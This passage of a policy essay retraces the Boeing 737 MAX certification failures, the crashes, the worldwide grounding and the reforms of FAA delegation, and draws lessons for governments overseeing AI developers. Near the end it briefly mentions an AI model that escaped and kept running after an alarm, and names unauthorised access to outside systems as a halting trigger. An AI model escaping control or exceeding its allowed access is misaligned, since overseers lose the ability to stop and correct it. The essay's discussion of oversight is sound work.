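or one in ten thousand. The review team said that this was not the industry's standard approach. It also offered little comfort in practice, because a faulty sensor could trigger MCAS during an ordinary climb after takeoff.

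The third assumption came from the rules. Because the MAX was a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, the FAA reviewed the changes and the parts they affected. The angle-of-attack sensors had not changed, so the review did not cover them. But the new software depended on them, and a sensor fault that had been manageable on the old aircraft could cause the software to push the new one's nose down.

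The review team believed that the FAA would probably have obtained a safer design if it had been more involved. That is plausible, though 24 busy engineers might have missed the problem too. Both the FAA and Boeing followed the established certification process, according to the Department of Transportation OIG. A host that reviewed only the differences between successive AI models would also risk missing a problem. For example, a model's existing ability to write code could become dangerous if the developer gave it access to the internet.

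### The crashes and the countries that trusted the certificate

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the flight deck, recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the switches that cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record that they had used the switches. The next day the same aircraft took off with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

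On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for such a failure to the flight manual, but let the aircraft keep flying. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. A sensor had again sent false readings, and MCAS had activated four times.

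Indonesia and Ethiopia had not tested the design as thoroughly as the FAA was supposed to. Under the international system, the manufacturer's home country certifies an aircraft, and other countries usually *validate* the certificate, accepting it after a more limited review or almost automatically. This is sensible because few countries could repeat a five-year certification. A Malaysian airline was the first to carry passengers on the MAX, two months after the FAA approved it.

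The European and Canadian regulators did some reviews of their own before the crashes. But they too depended on what Boeing chose to emphasise, and the 2013 plan included ensuring that a presentation to the European regulator described MCAS as part of speed trim. A second regulator adds little protection if it starts from the same incomplete description as the first.

### Who stopped the aircraft first

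Most countries could not have certified the 737 MAX, but many of them grounded it before the United States did. Ethiopian Airlines grounded its remaining MAX aircraft on the day of its crash, and governments followed over the next three days.

| Date in March 2019 | Some of the authorities that stopped the MAX |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China, Indonesia |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain, the European Union, the UAE |
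| 13 March | Canada, then the United States |

On 12 March the FAA still said that its review showed no systemic problem and no basis for grounding the 737 MAX. Canada and the United States reversed their positions and grounded it the next day, after satellite data suggested that the two planes that crashed had followed similar flight paths.

Other regulators had less information than the FAA, but they needed less to make their decision. Airliners worldwide had been suffering about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. If the MAX had made about half a million flights by then, and was as safe as other aircraft, the expected number of fatal crashes was at most 0.2. The probability of two or more was about

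1 − e^−0.2 × (1 + 0.2) ≈ 2%.

This does not prove that the design was faulty, since with many aircraft types in service, one could have crashed this often by chance. But the crashes were also similar, as both aircraft were new and crashed within minutes of takeoff. Grounding a safe aircraft for a few weeks would cost the airlines money, while leaving a dangerous one in service could lead to another fatal crash. A regulator could weigh these risks without knowing what MCAS was.

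Regulators' power to ground the aircraft still had limits. They used it only after the second crash, and could do so because a crash is public. They then had to decide when the aircraft could fly again, which takes much the same expertise as approving it in the first place.

### How regulators let it return

The FAA did more of the second review itself. HSToday reports that the agency decided whether the design changes complied with the rules, instead of delegating those decisions, and finished on 18 November 2020. According to the FAA (2021), it addressed faults including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated activation. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing still improperly influenced simulator tests during this review, which measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

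Europe's regulator made its own assessment of the aircraft instead of simply accepting the new American one. It reviewed the rest of the flight controls as well as MCAS, flew its own tests in September 2020, and asked Boeing to later develop another source of angle-of-attack data. When it allowed the aircraft to return in January 2021, it let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker and temporarily barred the use of the autopilot for some high-precision landings. Canada also returned the aircraft to service that month, with its own procedure for silencing the warning.

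The UAE lifted its ban in February 2021, when it could draw on the American, Canadian and European reviews. China, the first country to ground the MAX, did not approve the changes until that December, and its airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023. Poor relations with the United States may have contributed to the delay.

The international members of the technical review could study Boeing's documents for two weeks and reached blunt conclusions, but American export controls restricted some of the information they could see. They also admitted that they lacked the expertise to judge maintenance training, and left that question open. An AI panel that included Emirati or Saudi experts would probably face similar restrictions on access to an American developer's secrets.

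### The 2020 reform and what Boeing regained

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gives the FAA a say in who joins a company's certification unit. It also penalises managers who pressure unit members. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react before it delegates the related safety findings. DeFazio and Larsen, the two congressmen who led the House investigation, noted that the law also gave the FAA more ways to act against aircraft that depart from their approved design.

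The inspector general had made 14 recommendations of its own. Two were still open in June 2026, including one to update the changed-design rule, which had kept the angle-of-attack sensors out of the review.

Boeing never lost all of its delegated authority. In 2019 the FAA stopped it from issuing airworthiness certificates for finished 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the larger 787 because of production faults. After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited how many Boeing could build. By mid-2026 the agency had raised the limit from 38 to 47 a month, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

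The FAA (2025) renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025. From the end of September, Boeing and the FAA issued the airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months of similar findings, the FAA (2026) returned the job to Boeing from 20 July 2026. Alternating was a sensible way to test a delegate, although Boeing knew which weeks were its own. It was possible only because the FAA had inspectors who could do the work.

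These certificates cover the final check on each aircraft. The FAA has kept closer control over design. When it approved a smaller version, the MAX-7, in August 2026, the FAA (2026) stated that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. That approval took almost a decade. The FAA approved the largest version, the 737-10, in October after years of delay (Holloway, 2026, *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries*).

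### The case for delegation

Most aviation regulators delegate some of their work, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation need not make aircraft less safe if the regulator stays involved. The safety record supports this view. American airlines had one passenger death over roughly 90 million flights between 2010 and 2018, while manufacturers did most of the certification work. Airlines, pilots and air traffic controllers also contributed to that record, so it cannot show how much delegation contributed. It also excludes both MAX crashes, because they happened to foreign airlines. A home government that judged its AI developers by harm at home could similarly overlook harm in a host state.

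A stronger argument is that there is no realistic alternative to delegation. To replace Boeing's unit with the same number of government staff, the FAA would have needed about 33 times as many people in its Boeing office, and it would have had to hire many of them from Boeing. AI regulators are in an even weaker position, because the whole technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute would be small compared with a large developer's.

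Some delegation to AI developers is therefore unavoidable. South Korea already lets developers assess their own models, and a Gulf host would also have to delegate. The host's staff should decide which tests to run themselves, starting with those of new abilities or uses, and should repeat some of the delegated tests without warning. A lease or licence could require the developer to report any change made after a test. It could also let the developer's testers speak to the host's staff without going through a manager.

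The number of staff matters less than whether they know enough to challenge the developer's description of its model. The FAA lacked this absorptive capacity for MCAS. Staff should be especially wary of assumptions about how fast people react, because OpenAI's escaped model kept running for more than two hours after an employee acknowledged the alarm.

A host with very few evaluators could still agree in advance on events that would halt a training run, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to an outside system, or two similar incidents within a few months. It would not need to understand the cause before acting. But an AI incident may be visible only to the developer, so the agreement should require the developer to report such incidents within hours and let an outside evaluator check its logs. The agreement should also name the foreign institutes the host would consult before letting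 the run resume.
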